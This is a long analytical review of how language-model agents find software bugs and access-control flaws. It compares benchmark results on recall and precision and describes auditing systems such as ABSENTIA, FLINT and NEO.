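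The agent reads a module's code and documentation, along with other code that calls it, and proposes properties that it finds strong evidence for there. It then writes the tests and runs them. When a test fails, the agent considers whether the code is wrong or whether it misunderstood the property. If it misunderstood, it revises the test. When a test passes, the agent checks that the test was worth running. In one run, it noticed that its test was catching and hiding every error. After it removed that part, the test failed and revealed a bug.

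Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The researchers had Opus 4.1 score the reports, discarded the lowest-scoring fifth and reviewed a random sample of 50 from the rest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs, and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the package's maintainers. With a sample this small, the true share of valid reports could plausibly be from 42% to 70%. They then devised a better scoring scheme. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score, 18 were valid (86%) and 17 were worth reporting (81%).

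These percentages measure only precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. Nobody knows how many flaws the 933 modules contain, so the agent may have missed most of them. Anthropic's later study measures only recall, the share of real flaws that the model found.

The two researchers who reviewed the sample often disagreed about what counted as a bug. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.31. Kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

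κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If each reviewer had called half of the reports valid, they would have agreed on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.31 would mean they agreed on about 66%. The reviewers settled on a verdict for each report by discussion. The 56% therefore depends on judgments that two informed people didn't initially share, although neither was an expert in most of the packages.

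In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues asked maintainers, who know best what their code is for, about five bug reports. Three of the resulting fixes are now in the packages. One was for NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative ones. Claude used the mathematical fact that this distribution has no negative values, but its proposed repair was wrong, and the researchers had to trace the error to an unstable calculation themselves.

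General knowledge misled the agent in another report. A package for handling dates has a function that calculates Easter, and the agent tested whether the result is always a Sunday. For some years in the older Julian calendar it isn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because calendar systems differ, but agreed that it was confusing. In a further report, the agent inferred from the name of LookupDict, a component of a library for web requests, and its place in the code that it should behave like Python's standard dictionary. A maintainer had already told another user in 2022 that it wasn't meant to. Maaz and colleagues call this problem intent ambiguity and accept that their agent cannot tell a deliberate departure from a mistake. Both inferences were reasonable, and a human newcomer could easily have made them.

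### What the code does and what it should do

When one of this agent's tests fails, the agent treats the failure as a possible bug. Most tools that use models to write tests instead assume that the code is right. An automated test consists of a situation and an assertion, which states what the result should be. If the model bases the assertion on what the code currently does, the test can detect later changes but not existing mistakes.

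Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, measured this tendency in older models. They took correct assertions from 24 Java projects and asked each model whether they were correct, showing it either the original code or a version with a small, automatically inserted fault. The right answer is "yes" in both cases, since the assertion describes the intended behavior. When shown the whole surrounding class, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the assertions beside correct code and 47% beside faulty code. DeepSeek V3 fell from 55% to 39%, and Codestral, a model specialized in code, from 81% to 72%. The faulty code affected the models' judgments of what was intended, but they also made many errors when the code was correct, so the faults explain only part of their errors.

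The same study shows how much models depend on names. Developers had given the tests in one set descriptive names, such as one indicating that an existing path should cause an error. When the researchers replaced test and variable names with labels like "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. The code still did the same thing, so the model had been getting part of the intended rule from the names.

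Many tools that use a model to write assertions give it little information beyond the program under test. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reports that 75% of the tools it surveys for this task show the model the program, while only 30% provide a specification and 20% documentation.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, tested such a tool on faulty code from real projects. They inserted small faults into 145 past changes to three scientific and data-analysis libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version.

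The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code. A test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the correct code reveals the fault. A test with the opposite results enforces the fault, because it will fail once someone fixes the code. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The rest passed on both versions or failed on both. In one SciPy example, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling the function in the default way caused an error. The model wrote a test asserting that the default call should cause an error, although a developer is unlikely to want that.

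This doesn't show that the model believed the faulty behavior was intended. The procedure, copied from existing tools, had the model revise each test for up to six turns until it passed on the faulty code. A test that correctly failed because of the fault would have counted as a failed attempt, and the model would have had to change it. The ratio of enforcing to revealing tests therefore reflects the scaffold as well as the model. The agent built by Maaz and colleagues also saw a failing test, but it had to decide whether the test or the code was wrong. How often a model reports a violation depends partly on whether its instructions let it conclude that the code is wrong.

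Charoosaei and colleagues followed tests that enforce a fault through up to 14 months of changes to the three libraries, and 83% to 91% still enforced their fault at the end. Most of the others stopped doing so because somebody had rewritten the code they tested. The projects' developers wrote a test that would have exposed the fault in 36% of cases for SciPy, but in only 6% for Qiskit and 8% for pandas.

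For access control, such tests would also distort the evidence that people and models use to infer the policy. A model testing the faulty invoice route may write a test asserting that Ben receives Ana's invoice. When a developer adds the missing ownership check, that test fails, which makes the fix look like a bug. Until then, anyone who searches the test suite for the intended rule will find a test suggesting that Ben was deliberately given access.

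## How many authorization flaws do models find in real applications, and which do they miss?

Real applications rarely come with a list of their flaws, so the simplest test is to let a model search and then check its reports by hand. Semgrep published such a test in November 2025, in which coding agents looked for IDORs in large open-source web applications. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's Codex, tested separately with o4-mini and GPT-5-Codex. Together they found 15 real, previously unreported flaws and raised 93 false alarms, so about one report in seven was right. Claude Code found 13 of the 15. The researchers told the agents that the application had several IDORs, which may have encouraged the agents to report doubtful cases.

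The researchers sorted the 108 reports by where the application performs its check. Each cell below gives the number of real flaws out of the number of reports:

| Where the check is | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Codex (GPT-5-Codex) | Codex (o4-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 11 of 16 | 0 of 5 | none reported |
| In one function or file | 3 of 6 | 1 of 25 | 0 of 4 |
| In custom role logic or spread over several files | 0 of 19 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 1 |
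| In the framework or other code that runs automatically | 0 of 18 | 0 of 4 | none reported |

(The Claude Code column adds up to 14 real flaws, one more than Semgrep's total.)

The agents usually reasoned about a single function, or at most a single file. That is enough when an application has no check at all, or when a faulty check is in plain view. In one real flaw, a route was supposed to refuse callers who had no right to edit the requested user's record. But the code overwrote the caller with the requested user before the check, so it checked whether that user could edit their own record, which is always true. The overwrite and the check were in the same function, and Claude Code found the mistake.

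In a typical false alarm, a route passed a project number to a function in another file, and that function refused anyone but the project's owner. The agent saw no check in the route and reported a flaw. It was right that the project should be private, but wrong about what the code allowed. All 37 of Claude Code's reports in the last two rows of the table were false alarms. Other false alarms across the test concerned data that the developers meant to be public.

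The table counts reports, so it omits flaws that no agent noticed. To measure recall, the researchers needed a list of the flaws in the applications.

### Recall on a list of known flaws

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), published in August, uses such a list. Human reviewers labeled 275 places in four codebases, 144 of them as real IDORs. Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026), from July, explains the procedure. Each model gets instructions that define an IDOR, describe what to look for and what to ignore, and suggest a search strategy. A minimal scaffold lets it move around the code, and a rule-based program compares its reports with the labels. These are some of the results from the two months:

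| Model, with a prompt alone | Recall, July | Precision, July | Recall, August | Precision, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 38.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.0% | 86.0% | 34.5% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.0% | 87.0% | 29.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 88.0% | 24.7% | 75.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.6% | 68.4% | 24.4% | 76.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 23.8% | 86.3% | 16.0% | 82.6% |
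| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0% | 91.0% | 14.3% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | – | – | 6.7% | 88.9% |

In August, models given only a prompt had recall of 6.7% to 38.2% and precision of 68.0% to 88.9%. The run with the highest recall missed nearly 90 of the 144 flaws. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest precision but the lowest recall, finding about ten flaws and missing more than 130.

Precision has clearly improved since November 2025, when six of every seven reports were wrong. Newer models probably explain part of this, but the prompt also changed from a generic one to one that specifies what the model should skip. Prompts affect recall too. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (June 2026) reports that rewriting the prompt roughly doubled the number of flaws the models found.

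Differences between individual models are less reliable than the overall range. Claude Opus 4.8 found slightly more than GPT-5.6 Luna in July and less than half as much in August. GLM 5.2 shows the same instability on F1, a score that combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. For Claude Opus 5, it is 2 × 0.765 × 0.382 / (0.765 + 0.382) ≈ 0.51. GLM 5.2 scored 39% in June in Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), which describes the result as "one task, one dataset, one run". It scored 34.5% in July and 26.8% in August. Semgrep found that the rule for matching reports to labels changed its August scores enough to justify rerunning the benchmark. Some of the variation is unrelated to the model's ability. Kimi K3's recall was 24.4% through one hosting company and 21.8% through another.

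A few comparisons rest on more data. Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol Against GPT-5.5 for AI Code Security* draws on ten runs, and GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.5 at every setting. In several separate experiments in July, Kimi K3 had an F1 of about 6% on the largest of the four repositories, compared with around 20% for GLM and the leading commercial models.

The August article's title refers to Anthropic's Mythos model, which found only 20 of the 144 flaws, at 80% precision. This is not a fair measure of the model. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Claude Security, Anthropic's scaffold, which searches for many kinds of vulnerability at once, while the other models searched only for IDORs. Semgrep also used a language model to judge the Mythos reports and a fixed matching rule for the others. Semgrep sells a competing scanner, Semgrep Multimodal, and the list of 144 flaws would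 favor that scanner if Semgrep's researchers first found some of them with it.

### Knowing where to look

In the August benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across three scaffolds, a larger difference than between any two models with a prompt alone. In the July figures, Sol found 25% of the flaws at 88% precision with a prompt alone, and 73% at 53% precision inside Semgrep's scaffold. For 144 flaws, that is an increase from roughly 36 to roughly 105 real flaws found, and from roughly 5 to roughly 93 false alarms.

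Semgrep's scaffold uses ordinary program analysis to list an application's routes, then gives them to the model one at a time. According to Semgrep, models are good at judging a route they are shown but miss up to 90% of routes when searching on their own. Semgrep sells the scaffold, so it has a commercial reason to stress this, but there is independent support. When Yang and colleagues pointed two coding agents at single routes with known flaws, the agents flagged 92% and 97% of them. Both agents ran on a model closely related to the DeepSeek model that found 6.7% of the flaws in Semgrep's test when it had to search for them. Some of the difference may come from memorization, since the flaws Yang and colleagues used were already public.

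Some scaffolds don't help a model find more flaws. In June, Semgrep tested Claude Opus 4.8, which found 12.6% of the flaws with a prompt alone, 12.2% inside Claude Security and 43.5% inside Semgrep's own scaffold. Precision was between 64% and 71% in all three set-ups. Each real flaw cost $72.55 to find with Claude Security, $0.77 with the prompt alone and $0.62 with Semgrep's scaffold. Duarte and colleagues built a different scaffold that found 19 of 30 published access-control flaws at 51% precision.

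In a second August article, Semgrep (2026) describes 63 confirmed IDORs that its scanner found and Mythos missed. The scanner found 40 of them in all three of its runs, so most were not lucky hits. They fall into three groups, which are easiest to see in the invoicing application:

- A route lists the invoices of whichever company the caller names. It checks that the caller has logged in and that the company exists, but not that the caller works there.
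- A route checks that Ben may use his own account, then deletes an invoice by its number without checking that the invoice belongs to that account.
- A route approves an invoice for payment. It checks that the invoice is awaiting approval, but not that the caller is the person who should approve it.

Each of these routes performs some check, so a quick reader could easily conclude that access was handled, but the check doesn't cover the object the route then uses. To see this, a model has to follow the invoice number from the request through several functions to the database and notice that the check along the way covered something else. This fits the November result, in which Claude Code did best on applications with no check at all. But the 63 flaws are only those that Semgrep's scanner found, and flaws that both systems missed may look different.

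### What survives human review

*How to scan for vulnerabilities* reports that GitHub Security Lab, a research group at the code-hosting company, audited more than 40 repositories for vulnerabilities of every kind. Most of the repositories were web applications with many users. The lab's scaffold first has the model divide an application into parts and record what each part is for, how requests reach it and what an ordinary user can normally do. The model then suggests kinds of flaw that each part might have. Finally, it starts afresh and checks each suggestion against the code. It is instructed to consider whether the behavior is intended and to give a realistic way of exploiting any flaw.

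The model flagged 1,003 possible issues and, after examining them, classified 139 as vulnerabilities. Access control was the largest class, with 38 of 241 possible issues classified as vulnerabilities (15.8%). Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser, was second, with 17 of 131 (13.0%). Business logic had the highest rate, with 6 of 24 (25%). The model classified none of the nine possible SQL injection issues as vulnerabilities.

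GitHub's figures support a weaker claim than its conclusion that models are particularly good at finding logic bugs. The rate for access control is barely above the 13.9% for all classes together. The access control count is large mostly because there were many suggestions, which is natural for applications with many users. The rate for business logic depends on only six cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 45%. All these figures also come from before anyone had checked the model's verdicts.

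After removing duplicates, the researchers inspected 91 findings. They rejected 20 as false and 52 as too minor to matter, and kept 19 that were serious enough to report. So 78% of the findings were real, but only 21% were worth reporting. GitHub doesn't break these 19 down by class, so it's unclear how many of the 38 access-control findings are among them. The lab has since scanned more repositories and reported more than 80 vulnerabilities in total.

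In Outline, a document-sharing application, adding a person to a document requires permission to manage users, but adding a group required only permission to edit. An editor could therefore give administrator rights to a group they belonged to. The model reported this flaw on its first run, and its notes compare the two operations, as people do when they infer an intended rule from a similar operation. In WooCommerce, online shop software, the scaffold found that any signed-in customer could view guests' orders, including their names, addresses and phone numbers.

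The model also recognized when an inconsistency was harmless. In one application, people who could only read a document could duplicate it and edit the copy. The model noted the gap but didn't call it a vulnerability, because these people could have copied and pasted the text anyway. Most of the false alarms were mistakes a human auditor might make. When an application had several layers of checks, the model sometimes overlooked one, as the agents in Semgrep's first test had overlooked checks in other files.

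GitHub's audit doesn't measure recall. In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) tested the same scaffold on 26 small Python applications with 676 known vulnerabilities of all kinds. The scaffold found 7.7% of them, at 60.5% precision. They attribute the low recall to the scaffold's design, which limits it to three to five categories of threat in each application. Claude Sonnet 4.6, searching with a general prompt, found 49.8% of the vulnerabilities.

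*RealVuln* is of little help with authorization because Pellew and Raza give no separate result for authorization flaws, though they report that general-purpose models found 95% of the SQL injections. The applications are training exercises that their developers made vulnerable on purpose, and models have probably seen many of them. The labels also ignore intent. If a teaching application deliberately leaves out authentication, the benchmark still counts that as a flaw, so a model that correctly inferred the developer's intent and didn't report it would lose points. Pellew and Raza also sell a scanner, which ranks first by the measure they prefer.

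### Does a model read the rule or recognize a pattern?

A model that reports an IDOR may have worked out who should have access to the object, or it may have recognized code that resembles a well-known kind of flaw. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (July 2026) tries to tell these apart by making small changes to the code and scanning it again. The researchers chose one repository with 27 real IDORs because models had done worst on it, and ran five models and Semgrep's own scanner five times each.

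In one test, the researchers take a route that the model has reported as flawed, add the missing ownership check and change nothing else. If the report depended on the missing check, the model should no longer report the route. Another test replaces the names of variables and functions with meaningless labels. The flaw is still there, so the model should still report it. The last test uses safe routes that look much like faulty ones, such as a route that deletes any object by its number but admits only administrators. The model should not report these.

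Every model got a perfect score on the repair test, and scores on the safe look-alikes were between 0.97 and 1. Most scores were lower after renaming. Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 1.00, but three open-weight models scored between 0.83 and 0.85, and GPT-5.5 and Semgrep's scanner scored 0.78. These scores are imprecise because there were so few runs, and the interval for GPT-5.5 is 0.57 to 0.96. The renaming was also incomplete. In Semgrep's example, the function that fetches a file keeps its name, "get_file_by_id", so the code still shows what kind of object is being fetched.

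Semgrep concludes that the models reason soundly about the flaws they find and don't match patterns. Its tests rule out crude matching, such as reporting every route that fetches an object by its number. But a model could pass all three tests by reporting any such route unless the route compares the object's owner with the caller or admits only administrators. The repair in Semgrep's example adds that comparison, and the look-alike has that administrator check. A model using this pattern would wrongly report the invoice route in a company that lets colleagues see each other's invoices. To test whether a model works out the rule of a particular application, researchers would have to leave the route alone, change the evidence about the policy, for example by adding a help page that says colleagues can see each other's invoices, and check whether the model's report changes.

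Academic studies have generally found that surface changes affect models more than Semgrep's tests suggest. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which renaming variables, reordering code or changing its layout made detection worse without changing what the program did. *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) tested six language models on C and C++ programs. Renaming misled all six, and so did code that only appeared to make an input safe. The models that did best on unmodified code were not reliably the hardest to mislead.

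But names and comments don't always help a model. In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025), disguising the code usually made detection worse but sometimes improved it by removing misleading clues. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) reports that deleting only the comments led one small model to detect 8.6% more flaws.

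These studies mostly tested older or smaller models on other kinds of flaws, so they don't directly contradict Semgrep's results. They also treat names as a distraction, which is reasonable for memory errors because renaming variables doesn't change the error, but names are part of the evidence for authorization flaws. If renaming leaves a model unable to tell an invoice from a public notice, it should be less confident that a missing check is a flaw. A model that stops reporting flaws after renaming may therefore have had good reason to rely on the names.

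### The same scan, repeated

Semgrep's July test also measured how much a model's reports vary from one scan to the next:

| Model | Consistency between scans | Recall in one scan | Recall over five scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | 0.63 | 16% | 26% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.63 | 14% | 22% |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.84 | 16% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.95 | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 15% | 15% |
| Semgrep's scanner (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.93 | 21% | 22% |

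Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found nearly the same four flaws every time. Kimi K2.7 found about four in a typical scan, but seven over all five, because some of its discoveries appeared in only one or two scans. Repeating a scan is useful for flaws like these. If a model has a probability p of finding a certain flaw in one scan, and the scans are independent, the probability of finding it at least once in n scans is

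1 − (1 − p)^n

If a single scan finds a flaw with probability p = 0.2, five scans find it with probability 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67. For p = 0.4, the probability is about 0.92. But if p is zero, repeated scans never find the flaw, and p seems to have been close to zero for most of the flaws in this repository.

Other tests found more variation between runs. In Semgrep's first test, the findings from repeated runs with the same prompt overlapped only partly. GitHub warns that a second run of its scaffold can produce entirely different results, and recommends several runs, possibly with different models. A single scan that reports no flaws is therefore weak evidence that an application is safe.

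### The flaws that every model missed

Together, the five models found eight of the 27 flaws in the July repository, only one more than Kimi K2.7 found alone. All five models found the same four. Semgrep's scanner found two of the 19 flaws that every model missed. This is the hardest of Semgrep's four repositories, and Semgrep reports considerably higher recall on the others, so the share of flaws that no model can find is probably smaller elsewhere.

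A study by Echo, a security company, appears to show the opposite. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 scan three widely used open-source projects with the same scaffold. Of the 121 potential issues that remained after Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. On this evidence, using several models would be very worthwhile.

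The two results are compatible because the companies counted different things. Echo counted potential issues of every kind that any model reported, so its count could not include issues that all three models missed. Semgrep counted only IDORs on its list, so a model would get no credit for finding a real flaw that wasn't on the list. Models may well find different flaws in a large program yet all have difficulty with a particular kind of authorization flaw.

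Semgrep's researchers read the code at each of the 19 places and describe two reasons for the misses. The first is that, in about half of the flaws, the code that should decide on access is spread along the path of a request or buried in a long function. The second is how familiar the flaw is. The models found every IDOR in the part of the application that handles file downloads, but missed flaws with the same structure in the routes for documents, prompts and tools. In each case, the code fetches a record that belongs to one user and returns it without checking who is asking. Semgrep thinks the models learned the file download example and not the general principle, because tutorials use insecure file downloads as the standard example of an IDOR.

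This seems to conflict with Semgrep's conclusion that the models don't match patterns, but the two claims concern different flaws. The repair and renaming tests covered only flaws that a model had already reported, so they can show that a report about a file download depends on the missing check, but not why the model never reported the document route. A model might use a familiar example to choose which routes to examine and still reason properly about those routes.

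The same pattern could have other explanations. The models may never have opened the code for the document routes, and so made no judgment about it. Or they may have read it and decided that users of this application share documents, prompts and tools, whereas uploaded files looked private. That would be an error about the developer's intent, not a failure to recognize the structure of the code.

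Overlooked routes seem to be only part of the problem. Semgrep's scanner lists the routes and directs the model to each one, yet it found only about six of the 27 flaws in this repository, so the model must have looked at many faulty routes and judged them safe. The scanner was using Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the same approach found 60% of the flaws across all four codebases in August, so newer models may judge these routes better. A direct test would give a current model each of the 19 missed routes, with the code it calls, and ask who should be allowed to use the route before asking whether the code enforces that. This would show whether the model fails to infer the rule or infers it correctly but misreads the code. For repairing flaws, Liu and colleagues also consider inferring each application's precise intended policy an important next step.

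## What changes when the search is organised around an inferred rule?

Two auditing systems have a model examine every route, guided by a rule about access. ABSENTIA, which Duarte and colleagues published in October 2026, has the model state what each route must guarantee and then look for a request that breaks the guarantee. FLINT, which Yang and colleagues published that November, applies one general rule to every application. In FLINT, the model only gathers the evidence, and a separate program decides whether the code satisfies the rule. Both systems read source code and never run the application.

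### One route and one guarantee at a time

ABSENTIA starts by finding the routes, which is difficult in large applications. The applications in its test have a median of 220 routes and 151,000 lines of code, and the largest has more than a million lines. An agent told only to look for flaws chooses files to open as it goes and keeps no record of what it skipped.

One agent works out what the application is built with and how it decides who may see which records (by owner, by role or by both). Two more agents identify the expressions the application uses to declare routes, read user input, query the database and check permissions. An ordinary text search then finds every occurrence of those expressions, and the results are used to build a map that links each route to its code. If both agents miss an unusual way of declaring routes, the routes declared that way are missing from the map and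 no later step examines them.

Each mapped route then goes to its own agent, which reads the code and follows its calls into other files. The agent lists the properties the route should guarantee and looks for the code that enforces each one. It then tries to describe a request that the route would accept even though it violates one of these properties. For the invoice route, the property might be that an invoice goes only to the account that owns it, and Ben's request for Ana's invoice would violate it. A report has to include the property, the relevant lines, the request, the conditions under which it works and its effect. The agent can get these details only from code it has read, so a vague suspicion is hard to report. Duarte and colleagues call this procedure invariant falsification.

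The property is a plain-language description of the relation permitted for a single route. The language model infers it from the handler, the data model and the application's conventions, and nobody approves it before the search begins.

### How much comes from coverage

Duarte and colleagues tested ABSENTIA on BAC-BENCH, their set of the 30 published flaws from 25 open-source projects that CodeQL and Semgrep both missed. (Liu and colleagues gave the same name to their separate set of 46 flaws for repair.) ABSENTIA runs on MiniMax-2.5, an open-weight model that probably hadn't seen the advisories for these flaws. The earliest advisory dates from July 2025, and the documented training data for the model's family ends in June 2025.

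Each flaw comes with the code before and after the developers fixed it. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, a tool gets credit only if it reports the flaw in the vulnerable version and not in the fixed one. A tool that flags every route that looks up an object by number would fail this test. A language model decided whether each report described the right flaw. A security researcher judged 85 of the same cases without seeing the model's decisions and agreed with it on 81.

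ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws, or 17 under the stricter rule. MiniMax-2.5 found three when the researchers asked it to audit each application without the map or the procedure. It used an average of 59 of the 200 turns allowed per audit. It ended 24 of the 30 audits as complete and ran out of room for more text in the other six, so limits on turns and text do not explain most of the flaws it missed.

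An intermediate version shows which part of the system made the difference. It gives each route to its own agent, but asks only for the type of flaw and a reason, without a stated guarantee:

| Set-up (all with MiniMax-2.5) | Flaws found, of 30 | Reports per application | Reports a second model confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per route | 18 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One agent per route, with a stated guarantee | 19 | 77 | 50.8% |

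Of the 16 additional flaws, 15 came from covering every route. Stating the guarantee added one, which is within the variation between runs. This result, from researchers who don't sell the scaffold, agrees with Semgrep's finding that models are better at judging a route than at searching for one.

The comparison measures the benefit of making the rule explicit, and for recall that benefit was close to zero. It doesn't show that inferring the rule hardly matters. The agents in the intermediate version didn't have to write the rule down, but they still had to form some idea of who should be allowed to use each route, or they couldn't have recognized a missing check.

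A stated guarantee reduced the number of reports by a third, but it is less clear whether it removed the right ones. The second model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and judged a sample of reports from each version. If the rates it found hold for all reports, the intermediate version produces about 48 sound reports per application (40.5% of 119) and the full system about 39 (50.8% of 77). The full system would then remove about 33 unsound reports and lose about 9 sound ones, which is worthwhile.

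A security researcher on the team then judged 100 of the reports without seeing the model's verdicts. Of the 73 reports that both the researcher and the model treated as claims about authorization, the researcher confirmed 42% of those from the full system and 43% of those from the intermediate version. At these rates, about 19 of the 42 missing reports would have been sound, so stating the guarantee would have done no better than deleting reports at random. The sample is too small to settle whether precision improved, and Duarte and colleagues accept that it doesn't confirm the gain. The full system's remaining advantage is a shorter list of reports that still contains the known flaws.

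The list of reports is still long, and a maintainer has to read roughly two for every real one. They come in no useful order because ABSENTIA assigns its highest confidence to most of them. The median audit costs $44, and the most expensive application costs $316 to audit. After a change to the code, ABSENTIA can reuse its verdicts on routes whose files haven't changed, which make up 37% of routes in the median case.

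### What the model missed after reading the route

Of the 11 flaws that ABSENTIA missed, three were on routes that the map didn't include. For each of the other eight, an agent read the route but didn't report the flaw.

Duarte and colleagues repeated both steps with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5. It recovered none of the three missing routes. On the 27 mapped routes it reported 22 flaws, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5, but missed one that MiniMax-2.5 had found. The difference of three could be due to chance. In five repeated audits of eight smaller applications, the verdict never changed for six of them, and two of those six were misses. Some flaws therefore seem to be hard for this model to find even with repeated audits.

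An agent that reads a faulty route and reports nothing may have inferred too weak a rule, or it may have inferred the right rule and wrongly believed the code enforced it. BAC-BENCH records the guarantee each route should have met. Comparing those guarantees with the properties the agents listed for the eight missed routes would show which mistake was more common.

*Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that the inference itself matters. It describes NEO, a related system that examines applications built from many small services, often in different programming languages. A model infers which operations should require permission, program analysis traces how a user's request can reach them, and the model assesses whether the checks along the way are adequate.

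When Li and colleagues replaced the model's choice of operations with a standard list (database queries, file access and network connections), NEO found 14 of 42 known flaws instead of 39. The standard list leaves out actions such as giving a user a new role or fulfilling an order, which are sensitive only because of what the application is for. The comparison favors the full system because NEO itself had discovered 24 of the 42 flaws, but that alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a gap of 25. This test removed part of the model's unstated idea of what needed protecting, which ABSENTIA's intermediate version had kept.

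*Antaeus* (2026) applies a similar approach to programs in C and C++. It has a model derive the conditions under which a sensitive operation is safe, then compares each suspected flaw with similar operations elsewhere in the program. It found 20 flaws across 35 repositories with confirmed vulnerabilities, substantially more than general-purpose agents did at a comparable cost.

### A rule fixed in advance

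Other systems do not ask the model for the rule. An early one is BOLABuster, presented at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2024). Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built it to test a running application through its programming interface.

BOLABuster starts from the interface's specification, which lists the available operations and the data each one needs. A model picks out operations that take the identifier of a sensitive object and works out which other operations have to come first. For example, someone must create an article before anyone can comment on it. The model then writes tests in which one user tries to reach an object belonging to another. If the attempt succeeds, the system treats it as a possible flaw, and a person decides whether it is one.

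The rule here is always that one user shouldn't be able to access another user's objects. The obstacle to automating tests of this rule had been understanding the application well enough to operate it, and the model mainly helps with that. Unit 42 reports 15 flaws in Easy!Appointments, a scheduling program, and one each in Grafana and Harbor. It gives no figures for false alarms or missed flaws.

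The Harbor flaw let maintainers change project settings that the official documentation reserves for administrators. Maintainers are supposed to change many things, so without the documented rule, a test in which the change succeeded couldn't have shown that it was wrong.

### Why a defense needs proof and a defect does not

FLINT also uses a rule chosen in advance, but applies it to source code. The rule is Yang and colleagues' definition of correct authorization, which requires a sufficient check on every path to an access.

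For each route, the model writes two lists. One contains the stored objects that a request can select and what the route does with each. The other contains the statements that the model identifies as restricting which objects the caller may use. Every entry has to cite a line of code. The model does not assess at this stage whether the route is safe.

The checking program accepts every access on the model's list without proof and presumes that the access is unguarded. It counts a listed check in the route's favor only after proving from the code that the check does what the model claims.

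This is because the two kinds of error have different consequences. If the model reports an access that isn't in the code, the result is at worst a false alarm, which a maintainer can read and dismiss. If it reports a check that isn't there and the system accepts it, a real flaw is left out of the report and nobody looks at it again. Models are also prone to inventing checks, because flawed authorization code often contains something that resembles one.

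NEO, by contrast, accepts the model's judgment that an operation is safe. The model dismissed 69 suspected flaws. Li and colleagues checked ten of these dismissals and found all ten correct. That is encouraging, but a model whose dismissals were wrong a quarter of the time would still get all ten right in about one sample out of 18 (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056).

The business-intelligence platform's route for deleting access tokens is flawed because its permission function checks only the caller's own details. If the invoicing application had the same flaw and Ben tried to delete Ana's invoice, the function would check whether Ben may delete his own invoice. The check would pass, and the route would delete Ana's invoice.

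Every visible part of that check is right. It calls the correct function, names the operation correctly, and would stop the request on a refusal. The only error is where one value came from. When Yang and colleagues showed their model the code of the token route and asked for authorization flaws, the model reported none.

FLINT catches the error by tracing each value in a claimed check back to its source, which may be the caller's identity, the contents of the request, a stored record or a constant. A sound ownership check compares something about the caller with something about the stored object. In the faulty route, the owner comes from the caller and the invoice number from the request, but nothing comes from the stored invoice, so FLINT rejects the check. With the rule for this case switched off, FLINT accepted the model's defense of the token route and missed the flaw.

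### Checks that stand on only some paths

A sound check is still useless if a request can go around it. FLINT gives the caller's authority over an object a number, with 0 for none, 1 for reading, 2 for writing and 3 for full control. Where several paths lead to the same access, only the lowest value counts:

authority at the access = minimum, over all paths to it, of the authority established on that path

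Suppose the invoicing application deletes invoices through a function with two branches. One branch checks ownership, which establishes full authority (level 3), and the other checks nothing (level 0). FLINT takes the lower of the two, min(3, 0) = 0. Deleting requires level 2, so FLINT reports the access even though there is a correct ownership check a few lines away. When Yang and colleagues removed this analysis and counted a proven check wherever it appeared, FLINT flagged 49 of 69 known flaws instead of 61.

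Some checks are impossible to decide from the available code, for instance because they call a function in an outside library. FLINT therefore calculates the authority twice. The low estimate L counts only proven checks, and the high estimate H also assumes that the undecided ones work as the model described. Leaving aside some special cases, the verdict is:

- guarded, if L is at least the authority needed
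- a finding, if H is less than the authority needed
- an unresolved lead, otherwise

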